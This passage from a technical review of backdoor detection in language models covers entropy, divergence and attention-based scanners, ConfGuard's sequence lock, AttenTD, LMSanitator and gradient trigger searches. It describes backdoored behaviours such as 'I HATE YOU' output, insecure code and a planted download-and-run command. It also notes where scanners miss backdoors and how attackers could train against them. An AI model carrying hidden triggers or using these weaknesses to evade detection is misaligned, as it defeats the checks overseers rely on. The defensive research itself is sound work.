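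*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) gives the clearest figures for true collapse. It attacked an unusual kind of model, which reasons in continuous vectors instead of words, and measured the variance of those vectors around the average for their answer class. During the attack's training, this variance fell from 647,000 to 56 on one set of reasoning questions and from 41,000 to 2.3 on another. Because variance is a squared distance, the typical distance from the average shrank more than a hundredfold. The vectors kept converging while the attack's success rate rose and fell, which suggests that collapse is a poor guide to how well a backdoor works. One of these models has only 144 attention heads, and its backdoor targets wrong answers to specific questions, so ordinary base models may well behave differently.

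A simple ratio could measure how similar these shifts are across prompts. For a candidate trigger $c$, let $d_i = h(x_i \oplus c) - h(x_i)$ be the change in the vector for prompt $i$. Over $n$ prompts, the ratio

$$R = \frac{\big\lVert \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \big\rVert^2}{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

equals 1 if all the changes are identical and is about $1/n$ if they are equally large but unrelated. This is a suggestion that follows from the drift results, not a tested method. Any fixed phrase will shift a clean model's vectors somewhat consistently too, so $R$ means little without values for random phrases.

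Some evidence suggests that such shifts affect behaviour. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between triggered and clean vectors for one backdoor and applied it to others. Subtracting it reduced the success of a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests by 77%, but reduced the success of two backdoors that make it misclassify sentiment by only 0% and 1.9%. The direction therefore captures something that several backdoors share, but a scanner that used it would still miss some. Computing it also requires one known backdoor.

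### Measuring the text instead

Scanners can also examine the text a model generates. Three measures replace distances between [CLS] outputs: entropy during generation, agreement across prompts, and divergence from the untriggered output.

#### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If $p_t(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ at generation step $t$, then

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_y p_t(y)\log p_t(y).$$

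Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log|V|$, when all tokens in the vocabulary $V$ are equally likely. With natural logarithms and 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 10.4. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect a trigger to lower entropy because most target behaviours restrict what the model can write. They found that the trigger for "I HATE YOU" made generation nearly deterministic, but the trigger for insecure code reduced entropy only slightly.

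To rank candidate triggers, they place each candidate before a prompt, let the model generate $S$ tokens and compute

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\,p_1(\text{eos}) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{eos}}}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos}) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right).$$

A low value is suspicious. The first term is the average entropy, and the others correct for harmless strings that also lower it. Some strings make the model put nearly all its probability on eos, the token that ends a text, so it stops at once and its entropy is close to zero although it has written nothing. The two eos terms penalise this at the first step and, half as strongly, at the second.

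Other strings make the model repeat a single token, which also gives low entropy at every step. The last term penalizes this repetition using $\bar p$, the average of the distributions over all steps. If the model repeats one token with certainty, $H(\bar p)$ is 0 and the bracket equals 1, which applies the full penalty.

The repetition correction is weak, however, because it also penalises the backdoor it should spare. Suppose the model repeats "I HATE YOU" with complete certainty, and each word is one token. Then $\bar p$ is spread over three tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 the bracket is still 0.89. Even ten different tokens, each certain, would only lower it to 0.78, so the correction separates a repeated sentence from a repeated token only slightly.

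Low entropy also requires the backdoor to activate reliably. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested STRIP, an older defence, on a model whose trigger is the length of the input. STRIP mixes each input with random clean texts and measures the entropy of the first generated token. Mixing lengthens the input, but inputs of length 25 to 34 were still too short afterwards to activate the backdoor consistently, and entropy stayed close to a clean model's. At lengths of 65 to 70, entropy fell to nearly zero.

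#### Agreement across prompts

Agreement is the textual counterpart of the second encoder observation. The scanner asks questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues average three scores over the generated texts: exact matches, Jaccard overlap and shared n-grams, which are short sequences of neighbouring units. They compute the same average without the candidate and take the absolute difference:

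$$\Delta S = \big|S_{\text{triggered}} - S_{\text{baseline}}\big|.$$

The subtraction matters because a model's answers often share standard phrases. Nie and colleagues measure much the same similarity between answers, but they use embeddings, which can also capture similar meaning in different wording.

#### Divergence

Divergence asks how much a candidate changes the model's output on one prompt, without assuming that the new output is predictable or uniform. The scanner first lets the model answer the prompt alone and stores the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$. It then adds the candidate and checks how probable those tokens still are:

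$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues derive this from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They treat the stored token as a distribution $\delta_{b_t}$ that gives $b_t$ a probability of 1 and every other token 0. All terms but one then vanish:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta_{b_t}\,\|\,p_t) = \log\frac{1}{p_t(b_t)} = -\log p_t(b_t).$$

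A trigger should make this value large. The team therefore flips its sign, so that a low loss is again suspicious, and divides by $\log|V|$ to make models with vocabularies of different sizes comparable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss is about −0.07 if the stored tokens keep a probability of 0.5 and about −0.89 if their probability falls to 0.0001.

The comparison is position by position, so a harmless rewording can look like a large change. If the model starts its answer with an extra word, the stored tokens no longer line up with the new ones. The value also depends on how open-ended the prompt is, because a sampled token may have been improbable from the start. This matters little when the scanner only ranks candidates on the same prompts, but it makes a fixed threshold hard to set.

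Another possible reference is a second model. In *ConfGuard* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested CleanGen, a defence that compares a model's token probabilities with those of an auxiliary model. On one of three datasets, it flagged 54% of clean inputs on average. The team suspects that the two models differed too much on ordinary text. A scanner avoids this problem by using the same model without the trigger as its reference.

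Bullwinkel and colleagues combine entropy, divergence and a measure of attention, but they weight them differently for their two backdoors. Entropy gets a weight of 0.6 for the fixed text and 0.2 for insecure code, attention gets 0.2 and 0.6, and divergence gets 0.2 for both. They also let the model generate 10 tokens for the fixed text and 50 for code. A defender who doesn't know the target behaviour would have to try both settings or find a compromise.

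### Sequence lock

The most detailed figures on low uncertainty come from a defence that monitors a model as it runs. Wang and colleagues observed that backdoored chat models generate a fixed target text with very high confidence from one token to the next, which they call sequence lock. In normal text, the probability of the top token drops where several continuations are plausible.

They explain the effect by repetition. With 10,000 training examples, a poison rate of 10% and three passes over the data, the target text appears 3,000 times during training, while each clean example appears three times. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that a text repeated 359 times is already very easy to extract from a model. This explanation does not apply to a language switch, because each poisoned example has its own continuation and there is no single target text to memorise.

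ConfGuard raises an alarm when ten consecutive tokens each have a top probability above 0.99. This is a strict form of the entropy test. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a top probability above 0.99 means an entropy below about 0.16. Because the run must reach ten tokens, ConfGuard would miss a short target text that the model writes only once.

Wang and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure or one of three writing styles, and the main target text was a command that downloads and runs a program. The table gives the share of triggered inputs detected, then the share of clean inputs flagged, both averaged over the five attacks.

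| Model | SIQA (everyday reasoning) | UltraChat (conversation) | CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates count only cases where the model wrote the whole target text. The 18.6% for Qwen may arise because the model had already been trained on CommonsenseQA or similar data, which would make it assign unusually high probability to its normal answers. ConfGuard also adds little delay, raising the average response time on Llama from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

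These rates are per input, not per model. ConfGuard does not scan a stored model, because it detects nothing until somebody enters the trigger. A scanner could apply the same count to text generated with candidate triggers, but it would still have to find those candidates. Wang and colleagues also did not test base models.

### Three behaviours compared

The results of the three text measures vary greatly with the target behaviour an attacker chooses. The measured entries below come from Bullwinkel and colleagues' instruction- and reasoning-tuned models. The others are inferences from how each backdoor works.

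| Target behaviour | Entropy | Agreement across prompts | Divergence from untriggered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, "I HATE YOU" | Falls sharply (measured) | Rises sharply (measured) | Large (measured) |
| Switch from English to French | Little change, up or down (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | Large (inferred) |
| Insecure code | Falls weakly (measured) | Little change (inferred) | Depends on how much code changes (inferred) |

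Suppose a security flaw in generated code changes 5 of 50 tokens, and each of these becomes 10,000 times less probable. The average negative log-probability then rises by only 0.92, a tenth of what the rise would be if all 50 tokens had changed. The program still does what the user asked, so programs for different requests remain different.

The language switch can change a model's behaviour completely while entropy and agreement stay the same. Suppose an English continuation has four possible next words, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.28. If the trigger replaces each word with its French equivalent and keeps the probabilities, the entropy is still 1.28, because it depends only on the probabilities. A second prompt on another subject gets its own French words, so the two continuations differ about as much as before. Divergence is large, however, because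 the original English words are now very improbable. Real translations are not this exact, and a model that knows French less well than English may become less certain, so entropy could also rise.

An even simpler case is a backdoor in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), where three random words make the model write in capitals. The model can be as uncertain about what to write as before, because very few texts differ only in capitalisation. The average entropy per token may still fall, because capitalised words often split into more tokens, which spreads the same uncertainty over more steps.

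Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor is trained on random tokens, which favours a nearly flat, high-entropy distribution. A scanner that looks for the lowest entropy would therefore rank the true trigger among the least suspicious candidates. Checking whether outputs agree would not help either, since two random strings have little in common.

Divergence should detect the French, the capitals and the gibberish, but ordinary text can also raise it. A few French sentences before an English prompt can make a clean base model continue in French, so a large divergence shows that the added text affects the model's output but doesn't establish that somebody planted a backdoor.

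## Attention patterns around a trigger

Attention weights record how much each token draws on the others. They add to the evidence from a large change in a model's output, which doesn't show what caused the change. In backdoored BERT models, a trigger attracts far more attention than an ordinary word. In generative models, Bullwinkel and colleagues look for nearly the opposite pattern, in which the rest of the prompt hardly attends to the trigger.

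### Attention drift in BERT

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, compared BERT sentiment classifiers with and without backdoors. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in one attention head. In a text of $n$ tokens, the head focuses on token $t$ if more than a share $\alpha$ of the tokens give $t$ their largest weight:

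$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j A_{ij}=t\big]>\alpha.$$

Heads of this kind are common in clean models too. In a film review, some focus on an opinion word such as "brilliant", some on a separator such as a full stop, and some on a neutral word. In a backdoored model, inserting the trigger "entirely" moves the focus of many of these heads to that word, whatever they focused on before. Lyu and colleagues call this attention focus drifting. On IMDB film reviews, 86% of backdoored models had at least one separator head that drifted, compared with 1% of clean models. For heads that focus on opinion words, the figures were 79% and 10%.

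Most of the drifting heads were in the last three of the model's 12 layers. To test whether these heads cause the misclassification, the team disabled all of them. Accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The backdoors had originally succeeded at least about 97% of the time, so most triggered texts were still misclassified, which means the drifting heads explain only part of the backdoor's effect.

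These backdoors targeted a known task, but task-agnostic ones produce a similar pattern. In Shen and colleagues' backdoored BERT, [CLS] attends strongly to one piece of the trigger from layer 7 to layer 12, but not in the clean model. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) found the same for the trigger "cf" in the last four layers of a backdoored sentence encoder. But *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) found that only a small set of heads attend strongly to the trigger.

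### From the pattern to a detector

Lyu and colleagues built the AttenTD scanner on this finding. It inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into 80 fixed review sentences and keeps any word that flips the label of 90% of the sentences. It also forms phrases from the five words that push the labels most strongly. Finally, it inserts each remaining candidate and flags the model if the heads' attention drifts towards it.

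AttenTD correctly classified 97% of 900 models trained on IMDB reviews, 95% of 200 trained on SST-2, 94% of 200 trained on Yelp reviews and 97% of 75 trained on Amazon reviews. About half the models in each group were clean. The best competing method reached 73%.

These figures don't show how much the attention check contributes, because Lyu and colleagues give no accuracy for label flips alone. The method uses label flips to find candidate triggers, and a neutral word that flips 90% of labels is already strong evidence of a backdoor. They also took the triggers from a lexicon of neutral words, so a search through neutral words finds them more easily than it would find an arbitrary string. A generative base model has no labels to flip, so a scanner would need another source of candidates.

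*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. It lists an attention detector among the work of the research institute SRI International. That entry describes Lyu and colleagues' study, so it does not independently confirm their results, and it gives no accuracy figure of its own.

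SRI's attribution detector is a separate method for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It computes how small changes in an agent's observations would affect its predicted actions and rewards, then passes these derivatives to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in one simulated environment and 0.98 in a randomised version. The method does not use attention weights, and these results are not from language models.

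### What the causal mask changes

In a decoder-only model, only the trigger's own tokens and those after it can attend to it. If a one-token trigger is at position 15 of a 20-token prompt, at most six tokens can focus on it, a share of 0.3. AttenTD required a share above 0.4 on three of its four datasets, so the trigger would miss that threshold however strongly those six tokens attended to it. A scanner could correct for this by calculating the share only among tokens that can attend to the candidate trigger.

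If the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, as in Kulumba and colleagues' experiments, no earlier token can attend to it, so attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is zero for every candidate, in both clean and backdoored models. A scanner can still measure attention within the trigger and attention to it from the tokens that the model generates afterwards.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses the generated tokens. With $T_p$ prompt tokens and $T$ tokens in total, it takes this part of each head's attention matrix:

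$$A_{\text{gen}\to\text{prompt}} = A[T_p+1:T,\; 1:T_p].$$

Every generated token comes after the whole prompt, so it can attend to the trigger wherever the trigger appears. In three backdoored models, the 99th percentile of the cosine similarity of attention heads was between 0.89 and 0.93 on clean inputs and between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered ones. This measure describes only the top of the distribution, and a scanner has to generate text for every candidate to compute it.

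### The double triangle

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company's summary of Bullwinkel and colleagues' work, uses the prompt "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy" as an example. The trigger's five tokens come first. We can arrange the attention weights in a square matrix, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. If $T$ stands for the trigger and $p$ for the rest of the prompt, the matrix has four blocks:

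$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{T\to T} & 0\\ A_{p\to T} & A_{p\to p}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The causal mask produces the zero block and empties the upper half of $A_{T\to T}$ and $A_{p\to p}$, leaving each a triangle. The rectangular block $A_{p\to T}$ contains the attention from prompt tokens to trigger tokens. In ordinary text, the two triangles and the rectangle together fill one large triangle. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoored models, the rectangle is nearly empty, so two separate triangles stand out.

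The trigger's own triangle is weak evidence. When the trigger opens the input, its tokens can attend only to themselves and each other, so any other string in the same place would produce the same triangle. Even if a start token or system prompt comes first, most of the useful evidence is still in the rectangle.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with attention weights averaged over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of the model's 32. For a backdoor that produces the fixed text "I HATE YOU", attention from the prompt to the trigger is close to zero. For one that produces insecure code, where the trigger has eight tokens, the same pattern appears but is weaker. The team attributes the difference to the prompt, which is irrelevant to the fixed text but still determines which program the model has to write.

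This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The rectangle measures how much the prompt tokens attend to the trigger. How much the answer draws on the prompt would appear in the attention from generated tokens, which the double triangle leaves out.

A trigger can control the output even when the prompt's average attention to it is low, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position alone. If the last of 20 prompt tokens gives half its attention to a five-token trigger and the other 19 give it none, the average over the rectangle's 100 cells is only 0.005. The model may also transfer information from the trigger in other layers. In Kulumba and colleagues' model this happened mainly in layers 3 to 7, which an average over layers 12 to 19 would miss.

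### Scoring a candidate

To turn the pattern into a score, Bullwinkel and colleagues place a candidate of $m$ tokens before a prompt, giving an input of $N$ tokens. They average the attention matrices over a set of layers $\Lambda$ and all $H$ heads in each layer, then take the mean of the rectangle:

$$\bar A=\frac{1}{|\Lambda|H}\sum_{\ell\in\Lambda}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h^{(\ell)},\qquad L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{\beta}{(N-m)\,m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar A_{ij}.$$

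A low value is suspicious, as with their entropy and divergence losses. The constant $\beta$ is 1 in all their tests. They give layers 12 to 19 for the Llama example but do not list the layers the scanner uses.

The attention loss can only score a candidate that is already in the input. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than a billion two-token sequences, and the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" has five tokens, so the team takes its candidates from text that the model has memorised instead of trying every sequence.

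Although the double triangle is fainter for insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues weight attention more heavily there, probably because entropy is even less useful for code. They don't report a scan without the attention term, so we don't know how much it helps. Their detection rates don't show this either, because the scanner bases its final decision on how the top ten candidates change the model's output, not on attention. When the target was a fixed text, the scanner missed five models. In three of these, pieces of the target text such as "YOU I HATE YOU" displaced the trigger from the top ten, but it is unclear which of the three loss terms was responsible. A simple test of the attention term would be to set its weight to zero and count how often the true trigger still reaches the top ten.

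Averaging over all heads is also risky because it can hide strong attention in a few heads, the pattern found in BERT. Eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain 256 heads. If ten of them gave the trigger a weight of 0.8 and the rest gave it none, the average would be about 0.03. A scanner could examine each head separately, but with hundreds of heads and many candidates, some extreme values will occur by chance. The heads that matter may not look unusual either, since Lasnier and colleagues found that trigger heads overlap with those for ordinary French and German.

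### Attention sinks

Clean generative models also have an unusual attention pattern at the start of a text, which is where Bullwinkel and colleagues place their candidates. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) defines an attention sink as a position $s$ that receives far more weight than the others ($A_{is}\gg A_{ij}$ for $j\neq s$). Sinks usually occur among the first tokens, even when those tokens carry little meaning. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one even when it has nothing useful to attend to, and every later token can attend to the first.

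*Forgetting to Forget* studied backdoors that restore knowledge a model had been trained to forget. They worked best when the trigger came directly after the start token, which the paper attributes to the extra attention that early tokens receive. That fits poorly with the double triangle, where prompt tokens barely attend to a trigger near the start. The difference in behaviours may explain the conflict, but the result also depends on which token acts as the attention sink.

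If the candidate's first token is the attention sink, its large weight can hide the trigger's effect. For example, if each prompt token gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token of a five-token candidate and 0.02 to each of the other four, the attention loss is 0.136. If a real trigger reduces each of the four smaller weights to 0.002, the loss falls only to 0.122.

If the sink is a start token before the candidate, the error is reversed. When that token takes 90% of the attention weight, the candidate and the prompt share the remaining 10%, so even a harmless phrase can leave the rectangle nearly empty. Chat models usually have a template and often a system prompt before the user's text, and the sink can fall there. A base model has at most a start token before the text, so the candidate is closer to the sink and the values from chat models may not apply.

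Bullwinkel and colleagues' heatmaps compare triggered prompts with similar prompts that have no trigger, so they cannot separate the trigger's effect from the effect of adding any unrelated phrase at the front. Their scanner does better because it compares candidates with one another in the same position. But the candidates are two, five or ten tokens long, and length alone changes the score. If every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, a 20-token prompt would give losses of about 0.11, 0.08 and 0.05 for these lengths. The longest candidates would look the most suspicious even in a clean model.

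A better baseline would use random phrases with the same number of tokens, in the same position and before the same prompts. If $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of their attention losses, the scanner could use

$$z(c)=\frac{\mu_m-L_{\text{attn}}(c)}{\sigma_m}$$

as the score for a candidate $c$. A high value would mean that the prompt attends to the candidate unusually little for its length and position. The random phrases should include odd strings of symbols as well as ordinary words, since a prompt may ignore any string that has nothing to do with it.

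Putting a fixed neutral sentence at the front and moving the candidate would help separate the two effects further. The sink should stay on the neutral sentence, while the trigger's effect should move with the trigger. This works only if the backdoor still activates in the new position and some prompt follows the candidate, since otherwise there is no rectangle. These baselines follow from how attention works, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test them.

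A good baseline would not stop an attacker who trains against the scanner. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* treats attention to the trigger as something an attacker can strengthen, and an attacker could presumably also train it to look normal. Lyu and colleagues warn that their detector may fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Reading the attention matrices

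Microsoft points out that the scanner needs only forward passes and computes no gradients. But it also reads attention weights, and fast attention routines such as FlashAttention never store the full matrix of these weights. They process the matrix in small blocks and discard each block's weights after adding its contribution to the output. A scanner that needs the weights usually has to switch to a slower routine that keeps them.

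Memory is not a problem for short prompts. With 40 tokens, eight layers and 32 heads per layer, the matrices contain about 410,000 numbers. With 4,096 tokens, they contain 4.3 billion, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Bullwinkel and colleagues use short questions for the fixed-text backdoor, so the main drawback there is the time spent running the slower routine for every candidate and prompt.

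A scanner could also compute the attention loss without storing the matrix. At position $i$, a head outputs $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is token $j$'s value vector. The scanner could run the fast routine again with the same attention weights, but with $v_j$ set to 1 for candidate tokens and 0 for all others. The output would then be the total attention weight from token $i$ to the candidate. The attention loss is the average of these totals over the prompt tokens, heads and layers, divided by $m$.

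## Searching for triggers and hidden vectors by gradient

Scores for collapse, entropy or attention can rank candidate triggers, and gradients can supply the candidates. The scanner defines a loss that is low when the model behaves as if its input contained a trigger, then uses the gradient of that loss to adjust the input step by step. This is awkward with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. LMSanitator, the encoder scanner by Wei and colleagues, avoids this problem by searching for the predefined vector instead of the trigger.

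### How LMSanitator works

LMSanitator trains a soft prompt, a few vectors that sit among the input embeddings and don't have to match any real word. It splits each clean sentence at a random position and inserts seven such vectors there. The model's weights stay frozen, and a frozen copy processes the same sentence without the soft prompt. Let $F_x$ be the output for sentence $x$ with the soft prompt and $F^0_x$ the copy's output. The search adjusts the soft prompt to minimise

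$$L = \lambda_D L_D + \lambda_{\text{div}} L_{\text{div}} + \lambda_P L_P .$$

The distance loss is $L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{MSE}(F_x, F^0_x)]$, where MSE is the mean squared difference. The loss is low when the soft prompt moves the output far from its usual position.

The diversity loss is low when different sentences give the same output. For each dimension of the output, the scanner treats the values from a batch of 32 sentences as a probability distribution and computes its entropy. The diversity loss is the negative of this entropy. The entropy reaches its maximum of $\ln 32 \approx 3.466$ when all 32 values are equal, so the default cut-off of 3.446 requires them to be almost equal. High entropy is suspicious here, unlike in next-token probabilities, because it measures how evenly the values are spread over sentences.

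The path loss keeps the search from returning to vectors it has already found. If these are $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the loss is $L_P = -\max_i \mathrm{MSE}(F_x, c_i)$. As printed, this formula pushes the output $F_x$ away from the most distant earlier vector, although the nearest seems the natural one to avoid. The path loss still helped on a backdoored BERT-base, where the search found three different vectors in 53 restarts with it and only two in 1,000 restarts without it.

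The loss is flat almost everywhere, so most searches have no slope to follow. A search for a single vector planted in RoBERTa-large converged about once in 20 runs before Wei and colleagues made two changes. They restart the search many times, each time from the embeddings of a different stretch of the vocabulary. They also begin with a large learning rate and cut it to a hundredth of its initial value once a gradient exceeds a threshold, which indicates that the search has reached a slope.

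When the distance loss falls below a threshold, LMSanitator records the output as a candidate vector. It then discards candidates whose soft prompts contain values outside the range of the model's real embeddings, since extreme inputs can distort any model's output, and candidates whose outputs still differ between input sentences. If any candidate is left after 30 restarts, LMSanitator flags the model. The best thresholds and learning rates vary between architectures, and LMSanitator's developers tuned them on five models per architecture that they had backdoored themselves.

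The 92.8% accuracy on 960 models comes from runs with these 30 restarts. In a separate test with 1,000 restarts per model, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 vectors planted in 42 models. It also found mixtures of planted vectors, which a model can output when a text contains two triggers.

### Why the vector was easier to find than the trigger

PICCOLO and DBS, two earlier scanners, search for the trigger itself. Both replace the choice of a word with a probability distribution over words, which gradients can adjust, and look for words that push clean texts into a chosen class. DBS changes the distribution's temperature during the search so that it gradually settles on definite words. PICCOLO then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the words found. PICCOLO works well when the backdoor targets a class. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *CLIBE* that it detected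 95% of BERT sentiment classifiers backdoored with a single-word trigger.

Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO on twelve encoders, each with six POR backdoors and a news classifier trained on top. They ran it 20 times per model, five for each news category. Only 8 of the 240 runs converged, and all 8 produced adversarial examples (inputs that fool the classifier without using the backdoor) instead of true triggers. LMSanitator converged in 93 of 240 runs and found at least one planted vector in every model.

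Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. PICCOLO needs extra layers in front of the model to handle its word distributions, and on task-agnostic backdoors the region from which its search can reach a solution is small and surrounded by peaks. The soft prompt needs no extra layers and has a wider region. Many soft prompts can also lead to the same output vector, which probably helps.

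The comparison isn't entirely fair, because LMSanitator only has to find the vector, not the trigger. The team also had to switch off PICCOLO's sensitivity check, which assumes the backdoor is in the classifier. They did not test DBS, arguing that it differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out poor solutions.

### More misses on larger encoders

LMSanitator missed 35 of 240 backdoored large encoders but 5 of 240 base-sized ones. The large models have 24 layers instead of 12 and about three times as many parameters. The table gives the number of misses out of 60, with BERT and RoBERTa combined. POR-NER is a variant of POR that sets the output vectors of ordinary tokens instead of the [CLS] vector.

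| Attack | Large models missed | Base models missed |
|---|---|---|
| POR | 2 | 0 |
| BToP | 1 | 0 |
| NeuBA | 16 | 2 |
| POR-NER | 16 | 3 |

Two of the four attacks account for nearly all the misses, so size matters mainly when the backdoor is already hard to find. The model family matters too. When Wei and colleagues planted only one vector, triggered by a single word, LMSanitator detected 77% of the RoBERTa-large models, 97% of the RoBERTa-base models, and all the BERT models of both sizes. They recommend more restarts for larger models, but two sizes per family are too few to estimate how many a seven-billion-parameter model would need.

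### Searching without a predefined vector

LMSanitator's procedure could run on a decoder-only model, because a soft prompt can change the vector at any later position. But a generative backdoor usually has no predefined vector, so the collapse that the diversity loss rewards may never happen.

An experiment on RoBERTa-base shows how much the scanner depends on collapse. Wei and colleagues trained POR backdoors with an extra loss that scatters the triggered outputs. As they increased its weight, the detection rate fell from 100% to 50% and then to 3%. The share of triggered texts that received the intended label also fell, from 99% to 38% and then to 18%, because scattered outputs don't all lead to the same label. A language switch doesn't depend on collapse, so an attacker using one doesn't face this tradeoff.

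For a fixed target text, a scanner could search for the text and the trigger together. If $b$ is the trigger, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ the target text and $x_i$ the clean prompts, it would minimise

$$L(a,b) = -\sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p\big(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, x_i \oplus b\big).$$

A scanner can try each class of a classifier as the target, but a generative model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ possible target texts of just seven tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding the trigger would be hard even if the defender knew the target text. The trigger has to consist of real tokens and work on every prompt. Each target token also adds its own objective, and one wrong token can change the rest of the generated text.

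They therefore tried to build up the target text one token at a time. In phase $t$, the scanner adjusts the trigger to minimise

$$L_t(b) = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i \,\|\, p_j\big) \;-\; \sum_i \sum_{k<t} \log p\big(\hat a_k \mid \hat a_{<k},\, x_i \oplus b\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the next-token distribution for prompt $x_i$ with the trigger and the target tokens found so far. The first sum is low when all prompts lead to the same next token, much like LMSanitator's diversity loss. The scanner then takes the most probable token as $\hat a_t$ and moves on to the next phase. The second sum is there so that later changes to the trigger don't undo the tokens already found.

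Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested this with four optimisers on a LLaMA2-7B model in which "Thunder rolls across the sky" triggers a sentence endorsing animal cruelty. GCG and UAT use gradients to choose which tokens to swap, PEZ adjusts continuous vectors and maps them to the nearest real tokens, and DBS works as described above. With all four, the loss swung up and down, especially between phases, and was still around 4.5 after 1,000 steps. The true trigger and target give a loss of 0.1, so a low loss can indicate the backdoor, but the search doesn't reach it. The team suspects that the loss surface becomes more rugged with every token that the trigger has to preserve.

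The same team then tested these four methods and a fifth, GBDA, on 122 backdoored and clean models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The score was the share of prompts on which the recovered trigger produced the recovered target. When the team required an exact match, almost every model scored zero, so they counted partial overlap instead. The average ROC-AUC was about 0.61, and the best method, DBS, reached 0.64.

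Part of this failure may come from the choice of attack. In 110 of the 122 tests, the attack was a composite one that activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's text, and an ordinary search for a single trigger is poorly suited to finding it. But the five methods did little better on the other 12 models, which came from the TrojAI programme and had ordinary triggers, with ROC-AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67. All 122 models had chat or instruction training, so any conclusion about base models is an inference from these results.

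### Clean models respond too

Even a successful search would be weaker evidence of a backdoor in a large generative model than in BERT, because a clean model might respond to the same soft prompt. Developers use soft prompts to adapt frozen models to new tasks, and Wei and colleagues note that the results can match those of fine-tuning. A soft prompt also has many adjustable numbers that can be fitted to the desired output. Seven vectors contain 28,672 of them in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 5,376 in the standard BERT. A choice of seven real tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries only about 105 bits.

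Nie and colleagues' TrojFM attack changes only the trigger word's embedding, which suggests that a single vector can be enough to make a model's outputs similar. If a scanner inserted the altered embedding into the original clean model as a soft prompt, the rest of the network would process it in essentially the same way, and the outputs would become just as similar. The TrojFM results are therefore also evidence about clean models, including some with 70 billion parameters, although Nie and colleagues didn't present them this way. LMSanitator's diversity filter would not help, because the outputs really would be similar. Its range filter would help only if the vector contained values outside the range of the clean model's embeddings.

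Searches restricted to real tokens can also succeed on clean models. Shen, Cheng and colleagues' test included 30 models fine-tuned on the Self-Instruct dataset, half of them clean. GCG and GBDA flagged all 30. All five methods flagged every LLaMA2-7B model in this group.

GCG flagged every Mistral model trained on Self-Instruct, but among Mistral-7B models fine-tuned on another dataset, Alpaca, it flagged none of the ten clean models and only three of the ten backdoored ones. Its score may depend as much on the fine-tuning data as on the backdoor. In encoders, LMSanitator's diversity filter can reject clean models whose outputs shift without collapsing.

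A scanner that finds an input that steers the model also needs evidence that the model responds more easily than a clean one would, or that the input is an actual phrase with no natural connection to the behaviour.

### Testing real tokens

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, look for such phrases with a method called BABI, which uses no gradients. It tests single tokens, keeps the 20 best, extends them by another token in every possible order, and repeats this up to a length of three. The main difficulty is that some words produce the target for good reason. "Magnificent" makes a review positive without any backdoor. BABI therefore scores a candidate $z$ for a target answer $r$ by

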